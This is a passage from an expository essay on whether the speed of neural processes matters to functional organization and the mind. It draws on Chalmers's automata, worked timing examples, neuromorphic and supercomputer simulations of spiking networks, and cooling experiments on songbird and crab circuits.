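Van Gelder and Port support the claim of continuity with the example of tennis, in which a player reacts to a ball whose position changes continuously. They think the player must have equally fine-grained internal states. Weiskopf replies that the player needs to make only enough distinctions to hit the ball. Nerve fibers also carry signals over long distances as all-or-nothing pulses, probably because finer gradations would get lost in the noise. Between any two instants, some neurotransmitter will have drifted farther across a synapse, but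 this doesn't imply that the person's cognitive state has changed, since many physical states may correspond to one cognitive state.

Weiskopf largely agrees about timing. A listener who takes too long over one sentence misses the next, so durations affect how well a person copes. He thinks a modeler can supply them by assigning a time to each basic operation, like the 83 ms in the rotation example. The modeler may have to choose the figure to fit the data, but it can be tested further, because the same figure has to fit any other task that uses the same operation. The speed of neurons also limits what the figure could be. The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell called this kind of limit the real-time constraint. If an elementary operation took 10 ms, a 300 ms response could contain at most 30 of them in a row.

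Modelers must also supply the durations in dynamical models. Weiskopf's example is Decision Field Theory, a model of human choice that van Gelder had cited as a success of the dynamical approach. One of its seven parameters, h, is the time a person takes to consider one pair of anticipated consequences before attending to another pair. Its inventors, Jerome Busemeyer and James Townsend, set h by fitting it to the data. Similarly, in an equation for mental rotation where θ is the angle turned so far, dθ/dt = ω gives the value of θ at every instant, but a modeler would learn from the experiment that ω is 60 degrees per second, as with the 83 ms. This is a good answer to the charge that only computational modelers need extra assumptions, but it does not answer someone who thinks the correct value of ω is part of what makes the process mental rotation.

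Andy Clark would give time a larger role in the theory. Clark (1998), in *Embodiment and the Philosophy of Mind*, describes recurrent neural networks that carry information in how their activity develops over time, as well as in its pattern at one instant. According to Weiskopf, Clark has also suggested that the timing of a brain process may help determine which representation it is, so that an oscillation could serve as a symbol. Weiskopf thinks symbolic theorists should take the suggestion seriously, but doubts that it will satisfy the dynamicists, because it confines time to the machinery that carries the symbols.

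Even if rhythms are symbols, their absolute speed may not matter. Suppose that a rhythm of 40 cycles per second stands for "cup" and one of 20 stands for "key". If the whole brain runs at half speed, the "cup" rhythm drops to 20 cycles per second, but it still has the same effects because the circuits that respond to it have also slowed. If only the circuit that generates the rhythm slows by half, the rest of the brain will respond to the "cup" rhythm as it would to "key". A rhythm's meaning therefore depends on its speed relative to that of the circuits that respond to it.

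### Whether implementation includes timing

Weiskopf adds durations to a model without changing the definition of implementation, but Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, wants to change the definition itself. He accepts Chalmers's causal approach but thinks a theory of implementation for cognitive science needs more. A serial process and a parallel one can compute the same function, and psychologists use response times, together with what they know about the underlying machinery, to find out which one a person is using. He includes mental rotation among his examples because a standard formal model cannot represent its speed.

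He makes a similar point about breakdowns, using the example of a Turing machine built of steel and rubber. The machine reads a "T" or an "F" on a paper tape and replaces it with the other letter, but its head is so worn that it tears the paper. No one could predict this from a CSA description, because the list of part-states contains no information about wear. Miłkowski also considers abstract state machines, a more flexible formalism that can describe an algorithm at any chosen level of detail, and finds that they too omit whatever determines the speed of the hardware. In his view, a system implements a complete mechanism, described in enough detail that an engineer could build it.

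In his 2012 reply to commentators, Chalmers accepted that a CSA underdetermines the spatiotemporal characteristics of the systems that implement it, and pointed out that the specification of a Turing machine does too. The comparison shows that the omission is normal for a model of computation, but not that it is harmless in a theory of mind. To argue that it is harmless, he can appeal to his original paper, where he says that explanation by causal organization does not exclude other kinds. A biologist interested in the physical basis of thought may refer to neurons, and somebody explaining how a person acts in a particular place may refer to the place. A psychologist could refer to speed in the same way.

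Miłkowski's examples show that cognitive science needs timing as evidence, but timing can be evidence for a process without being part of it. Assuming that one second of each response went to something other than rotation, the fastest of Shepard and Metzler's subjects took about three seconds to mentally rotate an object through 180 degrees, and the slowest took about five. It would be odd to conclude from this difference alone that they were performing different computations.

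Miłkowski need not draw that conclusion, because he includes in a mechanism only the causal factors relevant to the capacity under study. The difference between three and five seconds is irrelevant to whether a system can tell if two shapes match, but it determines whether the system can do so within four seconds. So his definition makes timing part of implementation only if the capacity has already been defined to include a time limit, and whether consciousness includes one is the point in dispute.

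### Two chains and a latch

Although a CSA contains no clock times, its rules restrict relative timing. For example, a device might have an input switch, a chain of three cells, a chain of five cells, and a latch. All the cells start at 0. The first cell in each chain copies the switch, and each later cell copies the one before it. The latch records which chain first delivers a signal to its end, or the short chain if they tie, and does not change once it has recorded a result.

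All the parts of a CSA change together, so if somebody turns the switch on and leaves it on, the device goes through these states:

| Step | Short chain | Long chain | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 000 | 00000 | empty |
| 1 | 100 | 10000 | empty |
| 2 | 110 | 11000 | empty |
| 3 | 111 | 11100 | empty |
| 4 | 111 | 11110 | short |
| 5 | 111 | 11111 | short |

The short chain finishes first because it has three steps and the long chain has five. If each cell takes 1 ms to respond, the signals reach the ends of the chains at 3 ms and 5 ms. If the cells in the short chain instead take 2 ms each, its signal arrives at 6 ms and the long chain's still arrives at 5 ms, so the latch records the long chain.

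The slowed device no longer implements the automaton, and it goes wrong well before the latch responds. The rules require the starting state to be followed by 100 in the short chain and 10000 in the long one. At 1 ms the device has 000 and 10000, and at 2 ms it has 100 and 11000. The required combination never occurs, so inspecting the device at different moments would not help.

Slowing every cell equally has no such effect. If each takes one second, the signals arrive after three and five seconds, and the states are those in the table. The pace can also vary from step to step. If the first two steps take 1 ms each and the rest take a minute each, the short chain finishes just after one minute and the long chain just after three.

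Let tₙ be the time at which the device completes step n. The rules require each step to finish before the next, but put no limit on the gaps between these times. The short chain finishes at t₃ and the long one at t₅. With equal steps, t₃ is three fifths of t₅. In the example with minute-long steps it is about a third, and it could be any fraction between 0 and 1. So the automaton determines which chain finishes first and by how many steps, but not the ratio of their clock times.

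In another respect, the automaton includes more relative timing than the result depends on. If the cells in the short chain take 1.5 ms each, its signal arrives at 4.5 ms, ahead of the long chain's, and the latch still records the short chain. But the chains get out of step. The short chain is never at 110 while the long chain is at 11000, so the device does not implement the automaton. It could still implement a coarser automaton containing only the switch and the latch. So how much relative timing a mind needs depends partly on which level of detail matters for it.

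A slow part does no harm if the others wait for it. A computer simulating the device might spend much longer on one cell than on the rest, but it can store the new values separately and replace the old list only when all of them are ready. A delay in one cell then slows every cell equally, so their common pace varies but none falls behind the others. Neurons do not wait for one another in this way.

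A more detailed automaton can describe the device with the 2 ms cells correctly. After 1 ms, such a cell must differ from a cell at rest, or nothing would cause it to switch on a millisecond later. Its voltage might be halfway to the required level. We can give the cell a third value, "charging", which it takes for one step between 0 and 1. The short chain then needs six steps and the long chain five, and the latch correctly records the long chain. With smaller steps, the automaton can represent the relative speeds of the parts as finely as we like, but it still does not specify how long a step lasts.

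### Replacing the steps with equations

One could object that a brain has no steps, because it changes continuously. To meet this objection, Chalmers extends the automaton with real numbers as the part-states and differential equations for how they change, so that the discrete states and steps are "smoothed out". He doubts that this extension is necessary, because a discrete simulation could match the brain to within the brain's own random noise. Miłkowski is skeptical of the extension because he knows of no general model of analog computation that is universal, as some Turing machines are.

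Even without a universal model, continuous equations make it possible to define what it is for two systems to differ only in speed. Take two quantities that both start at 1 and decay according to

dx₁/dt = −x₁ and dx₂/dt = −2x₂.

The second always equals the square of the first, so when x₁ has fallen to ½, x₂ has fallen to ¼. If both rates are half as great, the quantities take twice as long to reach these values but still reach them together. If only the second rate is half as great, the two quantities stay equal to each other, and the system never passes through the state (½, ¼). Dividing the second of the original equations by the first gives

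dx₂/dx₁ = 2x₂/x₁,

which describes the path through the possible states with no reference to time. Halving both rates leaves this equation unchanged, while halving one of them alters it.

The factor of one half in the equation for a half-speed copy is then a special case. If a closed system obeys dx/dt = f(x), one that differs from it only in speed obeys

dy/dt = g(t) f(y),

where g(t) is positive and the same for every part. It is constant in a uniform slowdown and changes when the common pace varies. A partial slowdown needs different factors for different parts, and the system generally leaves the original path.

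Signals in transit count as parts of the system too. Consider somebody adjusting a shower whose water takes d seconds to travel from the tap. If x is the error in temperature, and the person corrects it at a rate k times the error they feel, then

dx/dt = −k x(t − d).

Whether the temperature settles depends on the product kd, which has no units. When kd is between about 0.37 and 1.57, the temperature swings back and forth and the swings die away, but when kd is above 1.57, the swings grow.

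With k = 2 per second and d = 1 second, the product is 2 and the swings grow. If everything runs at half speed, k is 1 and d is 2, so the product is still 2 and the same growing swings take twice as long. If the person slows down but the water does not, k and d are both 1, and the swings die away. Here a partial slowdown makes an unstable system stable. A partial slowdown can improve or disrupt how a system works, but it changes the course of events in both cases.

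Van Gelder and Port are right that differential equations contain more information about time than the rules of a CSA, but the equations for a system and its uniformly slowed copy differ only by a single factor common to all the rates. The mathematics does not determine whether that factor belongs to the functional organization. Chalmers's remark about smoothing suggests that the factor does not belong, since the steps he smooths out had no duration.

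### What the omission costs

A CSA doesn't specify how long each step takes, which is a fault in a theory of behavior. A CSA of one of Shepard and Metzler's subjects could answer correctly for all 1,600 pairs and still leave open whether an answer takes four seconds or four years. A theory of behavior has to add the durations, as Weiskopf proposes.

Whether it is also a fault in a theory of mind depends on whether two processes with the same steps could differ mentally just because one takes longer. According to Weiskopf, the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn thinks they could not. If the same mental state can occur in neurons and in silicon, which work at different speeds, then its duration is a property of the material and not of the type of state. Even if every possible thinker took equally long to divide 256 by 16, that time would not be part of what it is to do the division.

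This is convincing for division, because we can define division without mentioning anyone who does it. It is less convincing for pain or for seeing red, because the claim that a much slower system could be in the same state is what an opponent would deny. The lack of durations in a Turing machine is also no evidence about what a mind requires, because Alan Turing designed the machine to investigate what can be computed at all, and speed is irrelevant to that question.

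Chalmers requires a functional organization to be detailed enough to determine behavioral dispositions. If these include a disposition to answer within four seconds, no CSA is detailed enough, however many parts it has. He could avoid this problem by counting only dispositions that can be stated in terms of order, such as a disposition to answer before some other process finishes.

That works as long as the other process is in the automaton. The disposition to return a tennis serve depends on how fast the player is compared with the ball. A CSA of the player alone omits this comparison, so two players with the same CSA could differ in whether they ever hit the ball. A CSA of the player and the ball together includes it, because the ball must reach each position at the same step as the player reaches the matching state.

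## Spiking networks run faster and slower than a brain

The neurons in a brain depend on one another's speed. They send most of their signals as spikes, electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and look much alike. Because a spike's shape carries little information, the signal depends on which neuron sent the spike and, in some circuits, exactly when it arrives. A change of speed shifts the time of every spike, but whether this garbles the signal depends on what else has changed speed.

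### Finding the direction of a sound

A sound from the left reaches the left ear first. In 1948 the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed a circuit that could use this time difference to locate the sound. It has a row of neurons, each of which receives spikes from both ears and fires only if a spike from each ear arrives at almost the same time. The nerve fibers differ in length, so each neuron compensates for a different time difference. A neuron with a long fiber from the left ear and a short one from the right fires when a sound comes from the left, because the left ear's spike starts earlier but travels farther. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi later found fibers and neurons arranged this way in the brainstem of the barn owl, which can catch prey by hearing alone. Researchers still dispute whether mammals use the same method.

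If an owl's ears are 5 cm apart, a sound from directly to one side reaches the far ear about 150 microseconds after the near one. Suppose everything in the owl ran at half speed but sound traveled as usual. A neuron that used to compensate for a head start of 75 microseconds, and so responded to sounds roughly 30 degrees from straight ahead, would now compensate for 150 and respond to a sound directly to the side. The owl would presumably turn roughly 30 degrees and miss. If sound also traveled at half speed, the owl would turn in the right direction but take twice as long.

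### Two inputs to a leaky neuron

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron is a simplified model that shows exactly how speed matters. Each arriving spike raises the cell's voltage, which then leaks away. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the cell fires a spike and resets. The time constant τ is the time the voltage takes, without input, to fall to about 37 per cent of its starting value.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and each input raises the voltage by 0.6, so that one input is not enough. If the second input arrives a time Δ after the first, the voltage left over from the first is 0.6e^(−Δ/τ). The cell fires if

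0.6e^(−Δ/τ) + 0.6 ≥ 1.

This requires e^(−Δ/τ) to be at least ⅔, so Δ can be at most τ ln 1.5, or about 0.405τ. With a time constant of 10 ms, the inputs must arrive within about 4 ms of each other.

Both inputs could come from a single earlier spike that reaches the cell by two routes, one taking 5 ms and the other 8 ms. The inputs then arrive 3 ms apart, and the cell fires. The table shows what happens when all or only part of this arrangement is slowed tenfold.

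| What slows tenfold | τ | Gap between inputs | Voltage at second input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 ms | 3 ms | 1.04 | fires |
| Everything | 100 ms | 30 ms | 1.04 | fires |
| Only the conduction delays | 10 ms | 30 ms | 0.63 | silent |
| Only the leak | 100 ms | 3 ms | 1.18 | fires |

A uniform slowdown doesn't change the voltage at the second input, because that voltage depends only on the ratio Δ/τ. If only the fibers slow down, the first input almost completely leaks away before the second arrives.

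Slowing only the leak makes the cell less selective, although the table doesn't show this. Two inputs 8 ms apart would bring the original cell to only 0.87, too low for it to fire. With a time constant of 100 ms, the same inputs bring it to 1.15, and it fires. A neuron in Jeffress's row with this fault would respond to sounds from too many directions.

### Rescaling a whole network

The same reasoning applies to a network of any size. If a cell receives an input current I(t) through a resistance R, its voltage between spikes obeys

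τ dV/dt = −V + R I(t).

Let W be the voltage of a copy that runs s times as slowly, so that W at time t equals V at time t/s. Substituting this into the equation gives

sτ dW/dt = −W + R I(t/s).

This is the original equation with a time constant s times as long and an input stretched by the same factor, so the slow cell reaches its threshold s times as late. If its fibers also take s times as long to carry its spike, the spike reaches the other neurons s times as late, and the same reasoning applies to them. So if a designer multiplies every time constant, delay and recovery period by s and stretches the inputs to match, the same neurons fire in the same order, and every interval between spikes is s times as long.

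Slowing a network also requires slowing its inputs, which is easy to get wrong. A current that lasted 1 ms must last 10 ms in a cell that runs ten times as slowly. If it still lasts 1 ms at the same strength, it raises the slow cell's voltage only about a tenth as much. Random background spikes must arrive a tenth as often, so a cell that received 40 a second must now receive four. Unless those spikes also arrive at the corresponding moments, the slow network will match the original's averages but not its sequence of spikes.

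### Synapses that learn from the order of spikes

Synapses, the connections between neurons, have time constants of their own. In spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a connection usually strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. *Astrocyte-mediated switch in spike timing-dependent plasticity during hippocampal development* reports measurements from the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, in animals 13 to 21 days old. When the sender fired 5 ms before the receiver, the connection strengthened to 145 per cent of its starting value. When the sender fired 25 ms after the receiver, it weakened to 72 per cent. At 75 ms there was no clear change. *Synaptopodin is required for long-term depression at Schaffer collateral-CA1 synapses* reports similar figures for normal mice, with 139 per cent when the sender fired 10 ms before the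 receiver and 72 per cent when it fired 25 ms after.

If the spikes in a young hippocampus came three times as fast but the chemistry of its synapses kept its usual pace, pairs of spikes normally 75 ms apart would be 25 ms apart. A connection that should have stayed the same would then lose more than a quarter of its strength. In animals 35 to 42 days old, the same 25 ms gap would strengthen the connection by nearly a third. Changing the speed of only some processes can therefore do lasting damage, because the altered connections remain after the speed returns to normal.

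*The effect of synaptic plasticity on orientation selectivity in a balanced model* sets out the usual mathematical rule, in which the change in a synapse's strength shrinks exponentially as the interval between the two spikes grows. With a learning time constant of 20 ms, an interval of 10 ms produces about 61 per cent of the largest possible change. If the spikes slow tenfold but the time constant stays the same, the interval becomes 100 ms and the change falls to less than 1 per cent. If the time constant also grows tenfold, to 200 ms, the change is 61 per cent again. In a living synapse, the learning window depends on how fast the receptors work and on the release of chemical messengers, according to *Electrical stimulation methods and protocols for the treatment of traumatic brain injury*, so these would have to slow down too.

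### Patterns made of delays

Conduction delays can also make the same neurons produce different effects depending on when each one fires. Suppose that spikes from neuron A take 1 ms to reach neuron C and 9 ms to reach neuron D, while spikes from neuron B take 6 ms to reach C and 2 ms to reach D. If B fires 5 ms before A, their spikes reach C together and D 12 ms apart. If A fires 7 ms before B, their spikes reach D together and C 12 ms apart. If C and D are leaky neurons like those described above, the first sequence makes only C fire and the second makes only D fire.

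Eugene Izhikevich (2006) used the term "polychronous groups" for larger sets of neurons that fire in stereotyped patterns of this kind. *A mixed-signal implementation of a polychronous spiking neural network with delay adaptation* describes the key process as spikes leaving different neurons at different times and reaching a common target at the same time. In Izhikevich's model, the delays stay fixed while spike-timing-dependent plasticity strengthens some connections and weakens others, until groups form without being designed.

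These groups can partly survive a slowdown that doesn't slow the cells' leak, though the network would lose many coincidences that aren't exact. If A and B fire ten times as far apart and their fibers are ten times as slow, two spikes that used to reach C at the same moment still do. But two spikes that used to arrive 1 ms apart now arrive 10 ms apart. C doesn't fire, because its time constant is still 10 ms and the spikes must arrive within about 4 ms of each other.

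Izhikevich's network has 1,000 neurons, each with 100 outgoing connections, and the delays between excitatory neurons range from 1 to 20 ms. Pauli, Weidel and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducing Polychronization*, ran his program for five hours of model time and found 4,305 polychronous groups. They note that he linked such groups to attention and consciousness, among other things. *NeuroFlow* describes a simulator built from reconfigurable chips that ran a version of the network for 24 hours of model time in 1,435 seconds, about 60 times faster than real time. The network still produced precise, reproducible firing sequences at that speed. A 40-cycle-per-second rhythm in the model would then run at about 2,400 cycles per second by the laboratory clock, far above the gamma band.

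### Electronic neurons a thousand times faster

NeuroFlow calculates the voltages of its neurons, whereas BrainScaleS, a family of chips developed at Heidelberg University, uses real voltages. Each BrainScaleS neuron is an analog circuit in which charge builds up on a capacitor and leaks away, much as it does on a cell membrane.

The time constant of a leaking capacitor is its capacitance divided by the conductance of the leak. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (2015) explains that the BrainScaleS circuits have very short time constants because their capacitors are small and their currents are large. In the second generation, BrainScaleS-2, the time constants of neurons and synapses are 1,000 times smaller than typical biological values, according to *Versatile emulation of spiking neural networks on an accelerated neuromorphic substrate* (2019). A leak time constant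 of 10 milliseconds becomes 10 microseconds, and the cell in the worked example would fire if its inputs came within about 4 microseconds of each other. *Low-Power Neuromorphic Hardware for Signal Processing Applications* (2019) reports that the first generation was even faster, and that one second on it can cover up to 10,000 seconds of biological time, or nearly three hours.

The designers also have to keep the durations of different processes in the right ratios. *Accelerated Analog Neuromorphic Computing* (Schemmel, Billaudelle and colleagues, 2020) describes a synapse that delivers a current pulse lasting about 4 nanoseconds. The input line that receives the pulse has a time constant roughly a thousand times as long, and the membrane's time constant is typically ten times that of the input line.

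The voltages vary continuously, but spikes travel between neurons as digital messages, on clocks that tick every 4 or 8 ns. At a speed-up of 1,000, these ticks correspond to 4 or 8 microseconds of biological time. Timing errors can be larger when many neurons fire together, because up to 64 neurons share one digital control block, which sends out their spikes one at a time. If all 64 fired at once and one spike left every 4 ns, the last would leave about 250 ns after the first, a delay of a quarter of a millisecond in biological time. The worked example could tolerate that delay, but it would ruin an owl's comparison of when a sound reaches each ear.

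Manufacturing also introduces errors, because no two analog circuits come out exactly alike. If one neuron's time constant were 20 per cent too short, the equivalent of 8 ms instead of 10, it would not fire when two inputs arrived 3.5 ms apart, although its neighbors would. This small partial speed-up would change which neurons fire as well as when. Engineers calibrate the circuits to correct for such differences. The chip stores 24 adjustable analog values for each neuron, and Schemmel and colleagues simulate manufacturing variations in advance to check that calibration can bring every neuron into its correct range.

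Digital processors on the chip, rather than its analog circuits, calculate some of the slower biological processes, such as changes in synaptic strength. These processors have to keep up with neurons running a thousand times faster than biological ones. A digital simulator can pause its neurons until the slowest calculation finishes, but analog neurons can't be paused because charge keeps leaking from their capacitors. *Multi-timescale synaptic plasticity on analog neuromorphic hardware* (2024) identifies the processors' speed and their use of whole-number arithmetic as the main constraints. By adjusting the time step and rounding numbers up or down at random, the researchers could match a software version of a single synapse under four patterns of stimulation. This falls well short of showing that a large network would learn the same things at both speeds.

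BrainScaleS also cannot slow down enough to interact with its environment in real time. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* points out that the system's circuits cannot achieve the long time constants this would require.

### Real-time factors

In *Constructive community race*, Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) measure simulation speed by the real-time factor, which is the clock time a simulation takes divided by the model time it covers. At a factor of 20, one second of brain activity takes 20 seconds to simulate, and at a factor of 0.05 it takes a twentieth of a second.

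Researchers compare machines on a model of the neurons beneath one square millimeter of cerebral cortex, which has roughly 100,000 neurons and a billion synapses. When Tobias Potjans and Markus Diesmann proposed the model in 2014, simulating one second of it took several minutes. By 2023 a cluster of 35 reconfigurable chips called neuroAIx could run it 20 times faster than real time.

Larger models are much slower. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) reports that simulating ten seconds of activity in a model of a human hemisphere, with millions of neurons and billions of synapses, takes about 200 core-hours on a machine with 768 cores. If all the cores work throughout, the simulation takes about 16 minutes, a real-time factor of roughly 94.

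| System | Network | Real-time factor | Clock time for one second of activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS-1 (2025) | scaled-down cortical model | 0.0001 | 0.1 ms |
| NeuroFlow | Izhikevich's 1,000 neurons | 0.017 | 17 ms |
| neuroAIx (2023) | full cortical model | 0.05 | 50 ms |
| One graphics card (2023) | full cortical model | 0.27 | 0.27 seconds |
| SpiNNaker (2019) | full cortical model | 1 | 1 second |
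| SpiNNaker (2018) | full cortical model | 20 | 20 seconds |
| 768-core machine | human hemisphere | about 94 | about a minute and a half |

The fastest entry uses a modified version of the cortical model. The full network has more synapses than BrainScaleS-1 can hold, so its engineers reduced the number, and they also had to use a different synapse model to suit the circuits. The result shows that a network of spiking neurons can run 10,000 times faster than a brain, but not that the original cortical model would behave the same way at that speed as it does at its normal speed.

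SpiNNaker, a machine built from many small processors at the University of Manchester, is a better example of changing a model's speed without changing its relative timing. Its designers intended it to run in real time with steps of 1 ms. The cortical model needed steps of 0.1 ms to be accurate, so in 2018 researchers had to slow the machine by a factor of 20 to fit all the work in. They waited longer for results, but the neurons did not leak too fast for their inputs, because the whole model slowed down together. A year later, engineers had divided the work differently and the machine ran in real time.

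Communication speed limits how much faster digital machines can go. At 100 times real time, a computer has one microsecond to complete each 0.1 ms step, but an older network link between computers takes 5 microseconds to deliver a message. Graphics processors also lose time whenever they start a new task. One simulator starts four tasks per step, and each start takes at least 2.5 microseconds, which alone limits the simulator to about 10 times real time.

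In *CerebroSim* (September 2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues reported a simulation on the scale of a whole human brain, with 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses. It ran on 11.2 million processor cores of the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. The main part of the run took about 2,900 seconds, but the paper does not give the length of brain activity simulated, so we cannot calculate a real-time factor. The simulation uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, and its synapses do not learn.

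### The order of events inside the computer

In a digital simulation, the intervals between spikes are precise in model time but can be irregular in clock time. Steps in which many neurons fire require more computation and communication, so they tend to take longer. All the neurons therefore speed up and slow down together, and the network's real-time factor is only an average. SpiNNaker's real-time runs are an exception, because the machine has to complete every 0.1 ms step in 0.1 ms.

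Within a step, events in the computer can happen in a different order from events in the model. In one simulation of the cortical model, each processor core handled about 700 neurons, so neurons that fire together in the model can change state at different moments in the machine. As with the two chains and the latch, this does no harm if the computer holds the new values until the step is complete.

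The whole-brain simulator goes further and sends some signals ahead of schedule. Its message delays average about 76 steps and can reach 354. Feng and colleagues use this waiting time to keep the network links busy. The computer first sends the spikes due immediately, then those due in later steps. A spike can reach the right processor dozens of steps early, but it stays in memory and doesn't affect the receiving neuron until the correct step.

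So messages can physically arrive in a different order than they do in the model, while the neurons still affect one another in exactly the same order. On Chalmers's definition of implementation, a message waiting in memory counts as a signal still on its way. Anyone who thinks a mind depends on the physical timing of every event in its machinery would have to treat this simulator as a different case from a brain, even if it ran in real time.

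### What a coarse time step changes

Time steps that are too long can change what a model does. If a simulation allows spikes only at whole milliseconds, two spikes that should be 0.6 ms apart may become simultaneous. The sending and receiving neurons of a synapse may then fire in the same step, and the result can depend on whether the program strengthens or weakens the synapse first. Izhikevich's program and the first attempt by Pauli and colleagues to reproduce it handled such ties differently. This was one of several discrepancies that Pauli's team had to remove. With all of them present, ten runs of the team's version produced only five groups in total. Even after the larger discrepancies were fixed, tiny rounding differences could make two runs diverge completely after hours of identical spikes.

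To find out how the 1 ms step affected the network, Pauli and colleagues compared three versions of it. One kept Izhikevich's method, in which the voltage calculations were so unstable that some neurons reached 1,000 millivolts. Another calculated the voltages in steps of 0.1 ms but still allowed spikes only at whole milliseconds. In the third, both spikes and delays could fall on any tenth of a millisecond. An incoming current lasts for one step in this model, so shortening the step would have weakened every input. Pauli and colleagues compensated by raising the maximum strength of a synapse from 10 to 85 millivolts.

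| Version | Average firing rate per neuron | Strongest rhythm | Polychronous groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1 ms steps | 3.3 per second | about 40 cycles per second | 4,300 |
| Finer voltages, spikes every 1 ms | 2.7 per second | about 27 cycles per second | 13,000 |
| Finer voltages, spikes every 0.1 ms | 2.8 per second | about 25 cycles per second | 151 |

The coarse time steps produced most of the groups by making spikes coincide when the equations did not call for it. The 40-cycle-per-second rhythm that Izhikevich had associated with cognitive tasks was also an artifact. Neither error depended on the computer's speed. The original program would find too many groups on either a supercomputer or a laptop, and a slow simulation with fine steps would be closer to the intended model than a real-time one with coarse steps.

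Such an error can be hard to detect. Senk and colleagues recommend judging the accuracy of the cortical model by comparing the distributions of firing rates, irregularity of the intervals between spikes, and correlations between neurons. They report that replacing every synaptic strength with the average for its type leaves the correlations unchanged. In the comparison by Pauli and colleagues, the two versions with finer voltages had almost the same firing rate and the same irregularity, yet one had nearly 90 times as many groups as the other. Passing these tests is good evidence that a simulation has the right general activity at a new speed, but much weaker evidence that it has kept the fine-grained organization that Chalmers's principle requires.

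## Brain regions slowed by cooling

The designer of a simulated network can multiply all its time constants by the same number. The closest equivalent in living tissue is a change of temperature, which speeds up or slows down every chemical process, but not all by the same factor. Biologists express the effect as a Q₁₀, the factor by which a process speeds up when its temperature rises by 10 °C. Many biological processes have a Q₁₀ of about 2. For ion channels, the pores that carry current across a neuron's membrane, it ranges from 1.5 to almost 100, according to Tang, Goeritz and colleagues (2010), in *Precise Temperature Compensation of Phase in a Rhythmic Motor Pattern*.

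If a neuron cools by 10 °C, a process with a Q₁₀ of 2 takes twice as long and one with a Q₁₀ of 4 takes four times as long. Cooling should therefore slow some processes in each cell more than others, which could disrupt precisely timed patterns. Some circuits nevertheless keep their patterns over a wide range of temperatures.

### A slower song

A male zebra finch repeats a song motif that lasts between half a second and a second. Its syllables are about 100 ms long and always come in the same order, and the sound within a syllable can change in 10 ms. These durations vary by only about 1 per cent between performances. Two areas of the forebrain, HVC and RA, are central to the song. HVC sends signals to RA, which drives the neurons that control the vocal organ and breathing. Some researchers had suggested that HVC timed the syllables and RA timed the finer structure within them.

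Long and Fee (2008), in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, tested this idea by cooling each area separately. If the two areas timed different levels of the song, cooling one of them should stretch some durations and leave others unchanged. Their 0.7-gram device cooled HVC through two small gold pads resting on the membrane above its left and right sides, and changed the temperature of RA by half a degree at most.

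All ten birds sang more slowly with a cooled HVC, their motifs lengthening by 16.9 to 44.9 per cent depending on the bird. Over the first 6.5 °C of cooling, the increase was roughly proportional to the drop in temperature and averaged 2.83 per cent per degree. The song slowed immediately and stayed slow for an hour or more. The bird's vocal organ remained at body temperature, and the sounds of the song barely changed, whereas a slowed recording would also drop in pitch.

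Long and Fee found similar stretching at every timescale they measured:

| Part of the song | Average stretch per °C of cooling |
|---|---|
| Structure within a syllable | 2.88% |
| Start of one syllable to start of the next | 3.05% |
| Silent gap between syllables | 3.70% |
| Start of one motif to start of the next | 3.19% |

The slowdown was nearly uniform, but the gaps stretched slightly more than the syllables. With 6.5 °C of cooling, a 100 ms syllable would last about 119 ms and a 50 ms gap about 62 ms, so their ratio would fall from 2 to about 1.9.

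RA lies deeper in the brain, so Long and Fee cooled it with implanted gold probes in four birds. Tissue 0.2 mm from a probe cooled by as much as 10 °C, and HVC cooled by about 30 per cent as much. The song slowed a little, but only by the amount they expected from HVC's cooling, based on the first experiment. After correcting for this, they found no effect of RA's temperature on the length of the motif or on the structure within syllables. The cooling did affect RA's neurons, since it cut their spontaneous firing rate by more than half in anesthetized birds. But the bursts of firing that HVC triggers in RA were about as frequent as before.

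To explain the difference, Long and Fee suggest that HVC neurons fire in a chain. Each HVC neuron that projects to RA fires a single burst, about 6 ms long, at its own moment in the motif, and each burst may trigger the next. Suppose a chain has 100 links of 6 ms each. If cooling HVC adds 1 ms to every link, the delays accumulate and the motif grows from 600 to 700 ms. If HVC stays warm and cooling RA makes it respond 1 ms later to each burst, every sound comes 1 ms late and the motif still lasts 600 ms.

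Both experiments slowed only part of the bird, since the rest stayed warm. Cooling RA didn't change the song's intervals because RA delayed every signal by the same amount. Cooling HVC lengthened the intervals almost equally because RA and the vocal muscles follow HVC's timing closely and don't set their own.

### Cooling half of the circuit

A bird has an HVC on each side of its brain, and Long and Fee also cooled one side at a time in four birds. The birds sang normal-sounding songs that were slower than usual, but not as slow as when both sides were cold. If the two sides synchronized only at the start of a motif, the cold side would have been more than a syllable behind by the end and the song would have deteriorated.

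The stretching was less even than before, with some parts of the song slowing when the left side was cold and others when the right side was. The share of the song's elements that showed no significant stretching was 14 per cent with both sides cold, 71 per cent with only the left side cold and 43 per cent with only the right side cold. Long and Fee infer that control of the timing may switch between the two sides during the song, and that feedback through other areas may bring them back into step at the start of each syllable. If so, one side in effect waits for the other, as in a digital simulation. The sounds stay in the same order, but the ratios between their durations change.

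*Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* describes an experiment on seven male canaries in which cooling HVC by up to 5 °C stretched the song and the pulses of air pressure behind it. Further cooling broke many of the more complex syllables into shorter pieces. Brain temperature also varies naturally, by smaller amounts. A male zebra finch's brain warms up when he sees a female, and Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that this warming largely explains why he sings faster to her than he does alone.

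### A crab's rhythm from 7 to 23 °C

The birds' neurons work at a nearly constant body temperature, but a crab's work at the temperature of the sea. In summer, a Jonah crab (*Cancer borealis*) in shallow water can experience temperatures from 8 to 24 °C in a single day. Tang and colleagues studied its pyloric rhythm, which helps filter food in the stomach. Three groups of neurons, called PD, LP and PY, fire in turn. The PD neurons belong to a pacemaker group that inhibits the others while it fires. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron rebounds and fires, and the PY neurons follow.

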